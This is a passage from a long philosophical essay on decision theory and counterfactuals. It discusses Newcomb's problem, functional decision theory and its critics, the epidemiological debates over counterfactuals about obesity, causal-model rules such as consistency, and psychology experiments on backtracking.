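Yudkowsky then imagines a causal decision theorist named Bob who watches a thousand of these games. When another player takes only B2, Bob correctly expects it to contain the million. But on his own turn, he treats his choice as unrelated to the contents of the box. Yudkowsky asks why Bob should be a special case. Bob can answer that he was predicting before and is choosing now, and that a choice can be good evidence about a box without affecting it. A timeless decision theorist uses the same network to predict and to choose. The running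 computation works out how good the world would be given each of its possible outputs, and returns the output with the best result.

Not every correlation with your choice should guide it. Suppose a gene makes people chew gum and also makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89 percent of those who chew gum die of abscesses, compared with 99 percent of those who don't. Without the gene, the figures are 8 and 11 percent. Chewing lowers the risk of death with or without the gene, though it is also a sign of the gene. In Yudkowsky's network, the gene influences which computation a person's brain carries out, but not the output of any given computation. If we change the output to "don't chew", you are as likely as before to have the gene and more likely to die, so you should chew. The algorithm graph thus avoids the problem in the earlier example of the gene and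 the harmless food, where the timeless reading gave bad advice because we imagined the man without the gene.

### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory is a later version of the same idea. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented it to philosophers as a rival to the standard theories. An agent that follows the theory treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would be best.

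Yudkowsky and Soares considered asking instead what would happen if the agent used a different function, which is closer to Leong's question. They rejected this because the predictor has studied the function the agent actually uses. If we replace that function only at the moment of choice, the prediction no longer matches the agent's choice. To make them match, we must suppose that the predictor treated the original function as if it had a different output, which is what the change was meant to avoid. Leong can avoid this difficulty in Newcomb's problem by changing the agent before the scan. The difficulty is harder to avoid with the distant agent, who has never scanned anybody. We would have to change both agents, and our only reason would be that the problem describes them as carrying out the same computation.

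The theory keeps correlations between things that depend on the same function and drops correlations that are only statistical. For example, if a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. In Newcomb's problem, the theory gives the same expected payoffs as the rule that uses Cr(O/X), but that rule also treats chewing gum as evidence of bad genes.

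Functional and causal decision theorists sometimes agree about what to do but disagree about what would have happened otherwise. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a homeowner who receives a letter from a perfect predictor that never lies. The predictor sends the letter only if her house has no termites and she will pay $1,000 on receiving it, or it has termites and she won't pay. Both kinds of theorist say she shouldn't pay, because paying doesn't affect the termites. Suppose she has termites and refuses. According to a causal decision theorist, if she had paid, she would still have had the letter and the termites but been $1,000 poorer, so the perfect predictor would have been wrong. A functional decision theorist says that the predictor would have foreseen the payment and sent no letter, though she would still have had termites.

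They disagree about what to do when Death has foreseen where you will be tomorrow and will meet you there. You are in Damascus and can flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000, and surviving is worth $1,000,000 to you. If Death's location changes with your decision, you lose $1,000 by fleeing and gain nothing, so you should stay. If we change only the action, Death's location doesn't change with it. Let q be your confidence that Death will be in Damascus. Then

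EU(stay) = 1,000,000 × (1 − q)

EU(flee) = 1,000,000q − 1,000.

The more confident you are that you will stay, the better fleeing looks, and once you expect to flee, staying looks better. The two are equal only when q is 0.5005, and each is then worth $499,500. But you know that Death will find you either way. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an agent reasoning like this would refuse to pay $1 for a random coin that Death can't predict, since it already values its options as if it had about an even chance of surviving. This is a serious difficulty for causal decision theory, although many of its defenders accept that you will regret either choice in this problem.

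### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* presents objections he had made as a referee for a philosophy journal. One is that we don't know what would be true if a fixed function had a different output. If the function's output in Newcomb's problem is "one box", that is a mathematical fact, and supposing otherwise is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. In mathematics, anything follows from such a false supposition. If the output had been "both boxes", B2 would have been empty, but it would also have contained a million dollars and a round square. We also don't know whether we can change the function's output for one problem while holding its outputs for other problems fixed. If we can't, the agent may choose an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another.

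Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions and call this the theory's main drawback. They consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow from a conjecture before they know whether it is true, and an agent needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a predictor's answer would differ. This is a fair reply for an agent that doesn't yet know its own output, but less so for one that can prove what it will do, a case that a later section discusses.

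Schwarz asks why the agent couldn't suppose instead that it is the kind of agent who chooses a certain option. This supposition is at least possible, since some agents do choose that option. His suggestion is close to Leong's reading and works well when the predictor has examined the agent. It doesn't by itself explain why a distant agent would also choose differently, which may be why Yudkowsky and Soares wanted something stronger.

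But the stronger supposition can also change too much. In Schwarz's Procreation case, a man is deciding whether to have children. They would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the function's output had been "no children", the man would probably not exist, so under the theory he should have children. Changing only his action or his make-up has no effect on his father, so on the other two graphs he should not have children.

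A commenter replied that the case is impossible, since the father would have had children only because the grandfather faced the same choice, and so on without end. Schwarz answered that he had meant only a probable match between father and son, which needs no endless series of ancestors. The commenter had also argued that, with a probable match, followers of the theory are at least more likely to exist, which seems true but doesn't help a man who already exists.

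Procreation has the same structure as the dilemma with the distant agent, except that the man already knows what his father chose. An agent could use the algorithm graph and still hold fixed what it has observed, but functional decision theory doesn't do this. An agent following the theory uses what it observes to determine which output to vary (the output for an agent who has seen this), but still considers histories in which it would have seen something else. Procreation therefore counts more against this treatment of observations than against the algorithm graph.

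The same treatment leads to the advice on blackmail. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a blackmailer can publish something that would cost you $1,000,000 unless you pay $1,000, and will threaten you only after predicting that you would pay. Let e be the probability that the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay. A policy of refusing costs 1,000,000e dollars on average, and a policy of paying costs $1,000, so refusing is better if e is less than 0.001. For example, if e is 0.0009, refusing costs $900 on average. Under the theory, you should then refuse even after the threat has arrived.

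Schwarz finds this insane, because you are already being blackmailed and no choice of yours can change that. He also points out that in most of the histories that count in favour of refusing, nobody threatens you, so you have nothing to refuse. The antecedent must then be "if the function's output for this situation were refusal" rather than "if I refused". He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

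Yudkowsky and Soares defend their theory mainly by claiming that its followers end up better off. Schwarz grants that selfish followers often do better on average across a population, partly because fewer people blackmail them. But he prefers to compare how agents do once they face a given problem, however it arose, and by that measure causal decision theorists usually do better. He adds that an agent with enough pride to prefer ruin to paying would also deter blackmailers, without any change to causal decision theory.

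Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, proposes testing decision theories by intervening on the theory that a whole population follows, as education or public policy might, and comparing how well people do under each. Under certain assumptions, the best theory by this test is a new one, personal decision theory, on which each agent should maximise a subjective model of its own counterfactual utility. The test makes the comparison precise, but Schwarz could still object that a theory's score depends on the situations its followers get into as well as on how they handle them.

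### The person and the algorithm

Soares thinks we confuse a person with the person's decision algorithm if we say that you control a distant agent who carries out the same computation as you. Suppose two people in a room play a simple game in which each does best by cooperating if the other does. Both make the same short calculation and cooperate. Neither controls the other, but the calculation determines what both of them do. If they each had to draw a picture for a child instead, they would draw different things, because a drawing depends on much more of what each person is like. For the same reason, Soares would say that B2 is full because of the algorithm the predictor examined, not because of the whole person who later stands in front of it.

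This is partly a question of what we mean by "you", but the answer also affects how often the algorithm graph applies. Someone still torn between one box and two may be strongly influenced by temperament, along with half-remembered arguments, so few others will be running the same computation. In the discussion below Salamon's post, even a supporter of timeless decision theory would consider defecting against another person in the prisoner's dilemma, on the grounds that most people who have studied it have learned to defect and those who cooperate usually do so out of honour.

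A recent proposal would avoid some of the dispute by treating these theories as advice about commitments. Almost everyone agrees that you should bind yourself to refuse blackmail if you can do so before anyone predicts your response. The proposal is to resolve now, once and for all, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. You would then refuse the blackmailer and take one box, much as a functional decision theorist would, but you wouldn't have to believe that refusing is rational at the time or that your choice affects the past.

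When the prediction comes after the resolution, advice about commitments requires only an ordinary intervention at an earlier moment. Causal decision theorists already accept that you do better by becoming a one-boxer before the prediction. But your resolution has no effect on a distant agent who never learns of it. If we change only the act of resolving, the other agent's choice stays the same, and you still do better by committing to defect. To recommend cooperation, we must also claim that the other agent would have made the same resolution, and that claim requires the algorithm graph.

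## What has to be stated, and what people assume when it is not

The action, make-up and algorithm graphs lead to different advice because they change different things. A full specification also has to include what stays the same, how to work out everything else, and what to do if several alternative histories fit equally well.

### Ways of not being obese

Epidemiologists have argued for years over counterfactuals of the form "had this person not been obese". Miguel Hernán and S. L. Taubman objected that such an antecedent leaves out how the person would have come to weigh less. Different methods can leave the same person with the same body mass index (weight relative to height) but a different risk of death. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* gives the examples of exercise and liposuction, and quotes their view that the outcome at a body mass index of 20 is "too vague a concept"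 when we don't know how the person reached it.

Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Let B be 1 if a man is obese and 0 if he isn't, let E be 1 if he exercises and 0 if he doesn't, and let R be his percentage risk of dying within ten years. Suppose that

R := 10 + 4B − 3E.

An obese man who doesn't exercise has a risk of 14 percent. His risk would have been 7 percent if he had lost weight by exercising, and 10 percent if he had lost it through a perfectly safe operation.

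In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018), Pearl replies that the effect of obesity itself is well defined. An intervention on B sets the man's weight and leaves his habits unchanged, so the answer is 10 percent. Pearl imagines Nature changing the fat in a person's body without touching the things people have to change to alter it. He compares this to tyre pressure. We can change it only by changing the volume, the temperature or the amount of gas, but we still talk about how pressure affects the ride.

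Pearl also thinks we need such effects to judge practical policies. Nobody can simply stop people from smoking, but a government can ban cigarette advertising. If we knew that smoking had no effect on cancer, we would also know that no campaign against smoking could reduce cancer by making people smoke less. To study a particular method of reducing smoking, he would use a separate operation that names the method, or intervene on the method directly.

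Pearl is right that we can give the question a definite meaning. But a man deciding whether to take up running wants to know about the 7 percent, and he can't learn that from the effect of weight alone. Hernán and Taubman's demand has a drawback too. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that, if we accept it, states such as obesity and high blood pressure no longer count as causes, and epidemiologists can study only interventions.

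It is also hard to say when an intervention is specific enough. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), in *Authors’ Reply to*, find it entirely unclear what makes an intervention well defined in the approach they criticise. "Exercise for at least half an hour a day" covers swimming and running, for one year or for twenty. We can sensibly stop adding detail when the remaining differences no longer affect the outcome. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* quotes a proposal to test this by randomly assigning people to several treatments that reduce weight through different mechanisms. If their health improves to a similar degree under all of them, it matters much less which treatment we meant.

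"If she had taken both boxes" also leaves open whether she would have done so on a last-minute whim or because she had a different make-up.

### The guess and the coin

Suppose someone tosses a coin and covers it. You guess heads, and it turns out to be tails. If you had guessed tails, the coin would still have been tails and you would have been right.

That answer keeps the coin fixed. If we instead keep fixed the fact that your guess didn't match the coin, the coin would have been heads, and you would have been wrong whatever you guessed.

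| | Guess | Coin | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | heads | tails | no |
| We keep the coin | tails | tails | yes |
| We keep the mismatch | tails | heads | no |

Nobody would accept the bottom row, but probabilities alone give us no reason to reject it. If the coin is fair and your guess has nothing to do with it, the chance of tails is one half whatever you guess, and so is the chance of a match. The coin and the match are therefore both independent of your guess. We prefer to hold the coin fixed rather than the match because we know that the coin landed before you spoke and that guessing doesn't turn coins over. This is causal knowledge, and we would need it even if we knew every probability.

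In Newcomb's problem, we can hold fixed either the prediction or its match with the choice. The coin example can't decide between these. Keeping the mismatch was silly there, but your guess missed the coin by chance, whereas the predictor was right because it had studied the person who would choose. A one-boxer therefore has a reason to keep the match, while we had no such reason to keep the mismatch with the coin. A two-boxer will answer, as before, that the prediction has already been made. The example does show that nobody can "keep everything else the same", because if the guess changes, either the coin's result or the mismatch has to change too.

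The difficulty is worse with mathematical facts, such as the product on the two calculators' screens, because they have no order of cause and effect to guide us. The suggested rule of keeping whichever fact is simpler depends on our choice of terms. The match seems more complicated than the coin only because we defined it in terms of the coin. If we had started with words for the guess and the match, we would have had to define "tails" as the result that matches a guess of tails or fails to match a guess of heads.

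### The rule for the rest, and ties

Even when we have settled what changes and what stays the same, the answer depends on the laws or equations that connect them. Halpern (2011), in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, describes a night on which lightning strikes a forest, an arsonist drops a lit match, and the forest burns. Let L, A and F be 1 if there is lightning, a dropped match and a fire, and 0 if there isn't. In a dry forest, either cause is enough, and in a wet one, the fire needs both:

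F := max(L, A) in the dry forest

F := min(L, A) in the wet forest

If the arsonist had not dropped the match and the lightning had struck anyway, the dry forest would still have burned, but the wet one would not. The events of the night are the same in both cases, as are the change we imagine and the fact we keep fixed. So we have to learn the rule from something else, such as other nights or the state of the wood.

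The wet forest also produces a tie. Suppose we ask what would have happened earlier if there had been no fire, and we backtrack. Either there would have been no lightning or the arsonist wouldn't have dropped the match. If each could have been absent just as easily, would the arsonist have kept the match? Lewis and Stalnaker, whose theories already differed over Bizet and Verdi, disagree about the following principle, which Halpern states in symbols much like these:

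if P > (Q or R), then (P > Q) or (P > R).

Lewis rejects this principle. He allows several closest worlds, so "there would have been no lightning or no match" can be true while "there would have been no lightning" and "there would have been no match" are both false. Stalnaker accepts the principle because his theory assumes a single closest world, in which the lightning, the match or both are missing. A method that uses probabilities, such as the one von Kügelgen and colleagues proposed, can assign a probability of about one half to the arsonist keeping the match. These rules would lead to different decisions if, say, someone had to pay a fine only when it was true that the arsonist would have done no harm.

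Choices produce ties whenever there are more than two options. If a man painted his wall white, it isn't clear what colour it would have been otherwise. In Pearl's example, the instruction "paint the wall red or blue" produces a range of answers in a causal model unless we add assumptions that pick one out.

### Two meanings of "consistent"

Some rules apply to any counterfactual we work out by intervening on a causal model. Y(u) is the actual value of Y under background conditions u, and Y_x(u) is the value Y would have if we set X to x and kept u the same. David Galles and Pearl identified two of the main rules. *Team semantics for interventionist counterfactuals and causal dependence* (2017) gives them as follows.

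**Effectiveness:** X_xw(u) = x. If we set X to x, then X is x, whatever else we set at the same time.

**Composition** is the rule that if W_x(u) = w, then Y_xw(u) = Y_x(u). If W would be w when we set X to x, then also setting W to w makes no difference to Y.

The same paper notes that Pearl sometimes presents these axioms as the whole system, although the full version needs others, including one stating that each variable has at least one value and another stating that it has at most one.

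A rule about what actually happened follows from composition. Suppose we set nothing to begin with, so that the condition is simply that W is actually w. Composition then says that setting W to w would leave Y as it actually is. With X in place of W, this is the **consistency rule**:

if X(u) = x, then Y_x(u) = Y(u).

If the agent did choose x, the outcome under x is the actual outcome. In possible-worlds terms, if P is true, then P > Q is true exactly when Q is. This holds in Lewis's theory because no world is closer to the actual world than the actual world itself.

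All of these rules hold for the woman who took only B2 and found the million. If we set her choice to "both boxes", she takes both boxes, as effectiveness requires, and gets $1,001,000 because the prediction is still "only B2". If we also set the prediction to "only B2", which it already was, she gets the same amount, as composition requires. If we set her choice to "only B2", which is what she chose, she gets her actual million. The point counterfactual therefore satisfies the consistency rule, even though it describes a history in which a perfect predictor is wrong.

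That history is inconsistent in the other sense, the one Leong uses, because it contradicts the description of the problem. The consistency rule doesn't exclude this history, because the rule applies only when the antecedent is true, and she did not in fact take both boxes.

A counterfactual can also have the opposite combination. In our numerical model, X was 1, Y was 2 and Z was 2. Suppose we use the backtracking method, with all three variances equal to 1, to ask what Z would have been if Y had been 2, its actual value. The most probable answer is the actual one, but the method also gives some weight to histories in which U_X was a little larger and U_Y a little smaller, or in which U_Z was different. Z therefore has an average of 2 and a variance of 1.5. All these histories satisfy the equations, but the rule would require Z to be exactly 2. We can restore the rule by allowing only changes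 that the antecedent requires, as we did when we changed the woman's make-up only to fit a different choice.

The consistency rule also came up in the obesity debate, where Hernán and Taubman claimed that studies of obesity and mortality violate it. In our invented example, a man who stays slim by exercising has a risk of 7 percent. By the consistency rule, his risk "had he been slim" is also 7 percent. But if we read "had he been slim" as "had he had liposuction instead of exercising", his risk would be 10 percent, and the rule seems to fail.

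Pearl answers that this confuses the antecedent with the means of bringing it about. Statisticians who follow Donald Rubin treat consistency as an assumption that may be false in a particular study, whereas in causal models and in theories of closest worlds it is a theorem. *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference* argues that we should keep the rule and include any side effects of a treatment in the model. This seems clearer, but it doesn't make the side effects any easier to discover.

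Effectiveness, composition and consistency leave a lot undetermined, because Lewis's worlds and Pearl's models both obey them but don't always agree. Halpern shows this with an abstract example, which we can retell as a story about a party. Suppose there is no party, and Ann and Bob both stay at home. In the closest world with a party, neither goes. In the closest world with a party that Ann attends, Bob goes too, and in the closest one that Bob attends, Ann goes too. The theory of closest worlds allows this. But in a causal model without feedback, either Ann's going doesn't affect Bob's or Bob's doesn't affect Ann's. If Ann's doesn't affect Bob's, he would have gone whether or not she did, so he would have gone if there had been a party, which contradicts the story.

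### Whether the two camps are playing different games

The physicists Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that Newcomb's problem lacks part of its specification. (Benford knew Newcomb, who said that he would just take the one box, since there was no point in fighting a God-like being.) They call the one-boxer Fearful and the two-boxer Realist, and they trace the disagreement to two ways of writing the probability of a choice together with a prediction:

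Fearful: Pr(choice and prediction) = Pr(choice) × Pr(prediction, given the choice)

Realist: Pr(choice and prediction) = Pr(prediction) × Pr(choice, given the prediction)

Both equations are always true, but the best choice depends on who controls each part. Fearful thinks that you control how likely you are to make each choice, and that the predictor controls how well its prediction matches. If so, you do best by taking only B2. Realist thinks that the predictor controls how likely each prediction is, and that you control your choice independently of the prediction. If so, you do best by taking both boxes.

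Wolpert and Benford prove that you can't combine the two sets of assumptions. Suppose the predictor is right 90 percent of the time whichever choice you make, and you take both boxes half the time. The probabilities are then:

| | You take both | You take only B2 |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor expects both | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| The predictor expects only B2 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

When the predictor expects you to take both boxes, you do so nine times out of ten, and when it expects you to take one, you take both only one time in ten. So your choice isn't independent of the prediction, as Realist requires. In general, let α be the predictor's accuracy and z the probability that you take both boxes. If z is neither 0 nor 1, your choice is independent of the prediction only if

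αz / ((1 − α)(1 − z)) = (1 − α)z / (α(1 − z)).

This simplifies to α² = (1 − α)², which is true only if α is one half, so the predictor does no better than a coin flip. You can avoid the contradiction by always making the same choice. But then your choice determines how likely each prediction is, which Realist had left to the predictor.

They conclude that the predictor's exact accuracy is a distraction and that the problem is "not properly posed". Once we say which game is being played, there is one correct answer. Their proof doesn't depend on the order of events either. Suppose the predictor fills the box after you choose and bases its "prediction" on what it can find out about your choice. Fearful then worries that the predictor has seen the choice, while Realist is confident of having hidden it. A later paper in *Synthese*, summarised in ICFO's *New publication in Synthese*, agrees that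 Newcomb's problem lacks causal information and offers a correction to their formal proof.

Wolpert and Benford are right that the story doesn't say what you control. However, most two-boxers would not accept Realist as a description of their view. They accept that choices and predictions are correlated across many players, as the predictor's record shows, and deny only that the choice affects the prediction. Neither game includes the possibility we have used throughout, that the player's make-up K determines both the prediction and the choice. Adding K supplies the missing causal information, and everyone can then agree on all the probabilities. But the dispute continues, because we can still imagine a different choice either by replacing the equation for C or by changing K. To settle what would have happened, we need to know which of these changes to make as well as how the variables are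 connected.

### Definitions and purposes

A reader of one of Leong's posts went further and argued that there is no fact about what a rational agent should do in Newcomb's problem until someone defines "rational agent". The usual definition treats an agent's choices as free branches on a tree, with a payoff at the end of each path. A choice on such a tree can't affect what is already in a box. Real people are physical objects whose choices a predictor might foresee, so the problem falls outside the conditions the definition was made for. It is easy to say whether people disposed to take one box end up richer than people disposed to take two. But two people could agree on that, and on every other fact about the world and mathematics, and still disagree about which choice is rational because they mean slightly different things by "rational".

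Leong replied that if the usual idealisation breaks down, we can construct another that covers these cases. Another reader added that "rational" already has some meaning, and that we can test a proposed definition against what we want the word to do. In this reader's view, a definition that ignores what the predictor knows about the agent does poorly on that test, because it leaves out part of the problem. The critic answered that our ordinary idea of rationality doesn't pick out a single precise concept, and that we have no practical need to choose one definition.

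This last claim is too strong. A person standing in front of the boxes has to take one or two, and renaming the options won't settle which. But the critic has a point against anyone who starts from a supposedly shared notion of rationality and then claims that one theory captures it. If two definitions of rationality build in different counterfactuals, each will favour the theory that uses the same ones.

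Leong moved towards a similar view about counterfactuals. Leong once held that other kinds of counterfactual had meaning only insofar as they derived from the raw, or timeless, kind, but later gave this up as too absolute. Leong came to think that because we construct counterfactuals ourselves, it is a mistake to look for their one true definition. Leong compares them to the Ship of Theseus, whose owners replaced every plank over the years. If someone builds a second ship from the old planks, which one is the real ship depends on what we find it useful to mean by "the same ship".

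On this view, we should ask which definition serves our purpose. Leong still thinks raw counterfactuals are especially natural, because we very often know only part of the truth and want to list the complete, consistent states of the world that fit what we know. We may need a different definition for other purposes, such as reasoning when we aren't sure our own logic is correct.

One reader compared this to the view that probabilities are subjective. People may assign different probabilities to the same event, but each person's probabilities still have to add up. Similarly, we may be free to construct counterfactuals as long as we obey certain constraints. The reader's example of a basic constraint was essentially the consistency rule. That rule eases the worry that any counterfactual is allowed, but it doesn't help much with the boxes, since the point counterfactual satisfies it and so does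 the timeless one if we change the agent only when we have to.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues likewise regard intervention and backtracking as suited to different tasks, and they give examples. If a bank tells an applicant that she would get a loan if she earned $5,000 more, she needs to know what a rise in income would lead to, including its effect on her savings, so the bank should treat the rise as an intervention. But a historian who asks what would have followed if a government had acted differently may want a past that could plausibly have led to that action. The philosopher Julian Reiss has argued that historians therefore backtrack. These cases are fairly easy because we know what the answer will be used for. One-boxers and two-boxers both want to know which choice to make, so the purpose of the question doesn't decide between them.

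### What people assume

Lewis thought that people ordinarily keep the past fixed and backtrack only in special conversations. Psychologists have tested this, mostly with simple devices that have the same structure as the firing squad. Part A makes parts B and C run, and these make part D run. In some devices either B or C is enough to run D, and in others both are needed. The experimenters describe a device in which every part ran and ask what would have happened if B had not. Someone who imagines intervening on B will say that A and C would still have run, while someone who backtracks will say that no part would have.

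The early results conflicted. Steven Sloman and David Lagnado (2005) told people that A causes B and C, that B and C each cause D, and that D occurred. When asked what would have happened if B had not occurred, 80 percent said that D would still have occurred, and 79 percent said that A would have. The figures were 78 and 81 percent when concrete stories replaced the letters. So only about a fifth of the answers could have come from backtracking.

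Lance Rips (2010), however, asked about mechanical devices and found that people often backtracked, meaning that they revised the earlier parts. Their answers depended on how often those parts usually ran, how the parts combined, and whether each one always or only usually made the next one run. Rips and Brian Edwards then compared two wordings. When they asked what would have happened if part B had "not operated", almost everyone backtracked on a fully reliable device that needed only one of parts B and C. People backtracked less when the question said that B had "failed", which suggests a fault in B itself, or when the links between the parts were unreliable.

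*Back on track* (Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado, 2013) proposed that the order of the questions explained much of the conflict. Sloman and Lagnado had asked about D before A, whereas Rips and Edwards had let people answer in any order, and most had started with A. Gerstenberg and colleagues first repeated the "not operated" version online with 40 people, who each answered 72 questions about eight devices. The average answers had a correlation of 0.92 with those of Rips and Edwards. For a reliable device that needed both B and C, 24 of the 40 people backtracked when asked about B, and 8 answered as if they had intervened.

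They then split 320 new participants into eight groups of 40, gave each person one device, and controlled the order. In half the groups nothing had been running, and the question was what would have happened if B had operated. The table shows the results for devices that needed both B and C. The remaining people in each group gave answers that fitted neither pattern.

| What people had to suppose | First question | Backtracked | Intervened |
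|---|---|---|---|
| B had not operated (all parts ran) | about A | 13 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| B had not operated (all parts ran) | about D | 5 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
| B had operated (no part ran) | about A | 8 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| B had operated (no part ran) | about D | 3 of 40 | 16 of 40 |

In both cases, people backtracked more than twice as often when they had to think about the cause first. Gerstenberg and colleagues suggest that people work through a device one step at a time. When asked about D, they look at what leads directly to it and don't get as far as A. A question about A makes them consider why B would have been different, and they carry that answer forward. This partly supports Lewis's claim, since people asked only about effects usually assume the causes stay the same. But their answers change easily, and many people's answers don't match either theory.

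Lucas and Kemp, in *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning* (2015), tried to explain both kinds of answer with one model. In their example, someone cooks bacon, which sets off a smoke alarm. If the alarm had not gone off, would there still have been bacon? If we imagine that somebody disabled the alarm, there probably would have been. If we imagine only that the alarm was silent, there may have been no bacon to set it off.

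Their model also includes a number called stability, which measures how closely the hidden background conditions in the imagined case match the actual ones. Suppose people cook bacon on 90 percent of days, and the air currents carry enough smoke to the alarm on 90 percent of days. With a stability of one half, each condition has an even chance of staying as it was, and otherwise we draw it afresh. Each is then favourable in the imagined case with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. If somebody disabled the alarm, the probability of bacon is 0.95. If we merely suppose that the alarm was silent, it is

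(0.95 × 0.05) / (1 − 0.95²) = 0.0475 / 0.0975,

or about 0.49.

Lucas and Kemp tested the model in six new experiments and on the data from four experiments by Rips. They report that it predicted both average and individual judgments better than its rivals, including Pearl's. The model also doesn't assume that people consider only the smallest possible change. Someone with four siblings who is asked to imagine having more won't insist that they would have had exactly five.

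Other work suggests that people try to explain how the antecedent came about. Dehghani, Iliev and Kaufmann list a speaker's need for such an explanation among the factors that determine which causes people change. But Le and Ganea, who extended Rips's experiments, found that adults tend to use inconsistent strategies when they answer backtracking questions.

Most of these experiments concern machine parts and alarms, which have no character, so they are only indirect evidence of how people imagine a different choice. The contrast between "failed" and "not operated" is perhaps the closest parallel. A fault in one part resembles a proud man's momentary lapse, whereas if we hear that a part did not operate, we may ask what would have kept it from running. If a questioner says only "if Jim had asked", the listener has to guess whether to imagine a lapse or to consider what would have led Jim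 to ask, and the previous question may be enough to settle the guess.

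## Whether an alternative that could not have happened may guide a choice

If Jim's pride and yesterday's quarrel were enough to stop him from asking for help, then he could not have had the same pride, remembered the same quarrel and asked anyway. People imagine such histories easily and often decide by them. Leong accepts this only as a shortcut. An inconsistent model "could not have been", so anyone who cares about what could have been must rely on consistent ones in the end. Written out in steps, the argument against point counterfactuals is:

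1. The agent's make-up and the rest of the past, together with the laws of nature, fix the choice.
2. So a different choice with the same make-up and the same past could not have happened.
3. When a history that could have happened and one that could not give different advice, only the possible one should guide the choice.
4. Therefore point counterfactuals should not guide a choice when consistent counterfactuals give different advice.

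The first premise, which applies determinism to a single decision, may be false. If a chance event in the brain can change a decision, the same person with the same past could have chosen otherwise, and the point counterfactual is consistent. It would be odd, though, if the right way to reason about two boxes depended on whether physics is deterministic.

The second premise must cover the whole past, not only the agent's make-up, because a last-minute whim can make a person act out of character without breaking any law of nature. It also needs a strict sense of "could". Lewis would say that we usually ignore most of the microscopic facts when we say what someone could have done. But if "could" means compatible with all the earlier facts and laws, the premise is true if determinism is.

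The strict sense also rules out timeless counterfactuals, which is a problem for Leong. The woman who took only B2 had a one-boxer's make-up a week earlier and, given that fact, could not have had a two-boxer's make-up. Under determinism, every alternative to an actual choice conflicts with something that is actually true, so a supporter of the argument has to explain why breaking a law is worse than changing the past.

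### A broken law or a different past

Gallow presents the difficulty as a conflict between four plausible claims. Suppose the laws are deterministic, nothing ever breaks them, and you chose option *a*.

- If you hadn't chosen *a*, no law would have been broken.
- If you hadn't chosen *a*, the universe would have begun in the same state.
- If you hadn't chosen *a*, at least one thing that is true would have been false.
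- If P > Q and P > R, and Q and R together guarantee S, then P > S.

The initial state and the laws together guarantee everything that happens. So if both would have been the same, the last claim implies that everything actually true would still have been true, including that you chose *a*. This contradicts the third claim. If we gave up the third claim, nothing would depend on what you choose, and all your options would have the same expected utility.

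Lewis gives up the claim about the laws. Gallow objects that, on this view, our best theories of fundamental physics would have been false if you had decided not to read a certain paper. In a 2016 paper against counterfactual miracles, Cian Dorr keeps the claim about the laws and gives up the claim about the initial state. On his view, if you had dropped a cup this morning, the universe would have been slightly different all the way back to its beginning.

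It also sounds strange to say that the past would have been different. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren (2021) report Dorr's answer that the differences would be small, in matters like the exact arrangement of atoms. People spend their lives trying to discover the laws of nature, and we hope they succeed, but hardly anyone tries to discover exactly where every particle was in the remote past. It is therefore less absurd to say that the arrangement would have been different than to say that the laws would have been. Williamson and Sandgren accept the comparison but still count the changed past as a drawback.

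Dorr's changed past is not the same as a timeless counterfactual. The atoms might differ just enough to produce a last-minute whim that a predictor can't foresee, which would leave the agent's character and the prediction unchanged. The argument from consistency therefore supports the timeless reading only if every lawful way of reaching the other choice also changes the prediction.

Gallow wants to keep both the laws and the past, so he gives up the last of the four claims. On his view, the counterfactuals that matter for decisions hold fixed whatever the antecedent doesn't causally influence. Your choice influences neither the laws nor the initial state of the universe, so both would have been the same if you had chosen differently. But we can't combine these two counterfactuals and draw conclusions from them.

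In the world that consists of one number growing by two every hour, the number is 10 at noon. If it had been 11, the law would still have held, and the number would still have been 8 an hour earlier. But we may not combine these two claims to infer that the number would then have been 10 at noon. This restriction is a serious drawback, because we routinely combine counterfactuals. Gallow accepts it partly because the alternatives lead to bad bets.

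### Suzie's bet on the past

In *Causal Decision Theory is false* (2010), the philosopher Arif Ahmed tests these views with two bets. He describes a woman named Suzie who believes in determinism but also that she can choose freely. She can raise her hand or lower it, and each act places a bet on P, the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now lowers her hand.

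| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Suzie raises her hand | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Suzie lowers her hand | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Suzie can't affect the state of the world 10 million years before Christ. On Lewis's theory, if she had acted differently, a small miracle would have happened just before her act, and the distant past would have been the same. P therefore has the same probability p whichever act we suppose:

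EU(raise) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

EU(lower) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Raising her hand is better for Suzie by $9, whatever p is. But if she raises it, the past did not determine that she would lower it, so P is false and she loses $1, whereas if she lowers it, P is true and she wins $1. She knows all this before she chooses. A bookmaker who also knew this could win $1 from every hand-raiser each time they played.

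Suzie gets better advice from a theory on which the past would have been different if she had chosen differently. On such a theory, if she raised her hand, the distant past would have been one that led her to raise it, and she would lose $1. If she lowered it, she would win $1, so she should lower it.

The bet has the structure of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, but Ahmed argues that it adds something. Many thoughtful people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, whereas everyone he asked about Suzie's bet, in seminars and in pubs, preferred to lower their hand. That included causal decision theorists, who insisted that their theory doesn't really recommend raising it. Suzie also only has to believe in determinism, as many sensible people do, rather than in a supernatural predictor.

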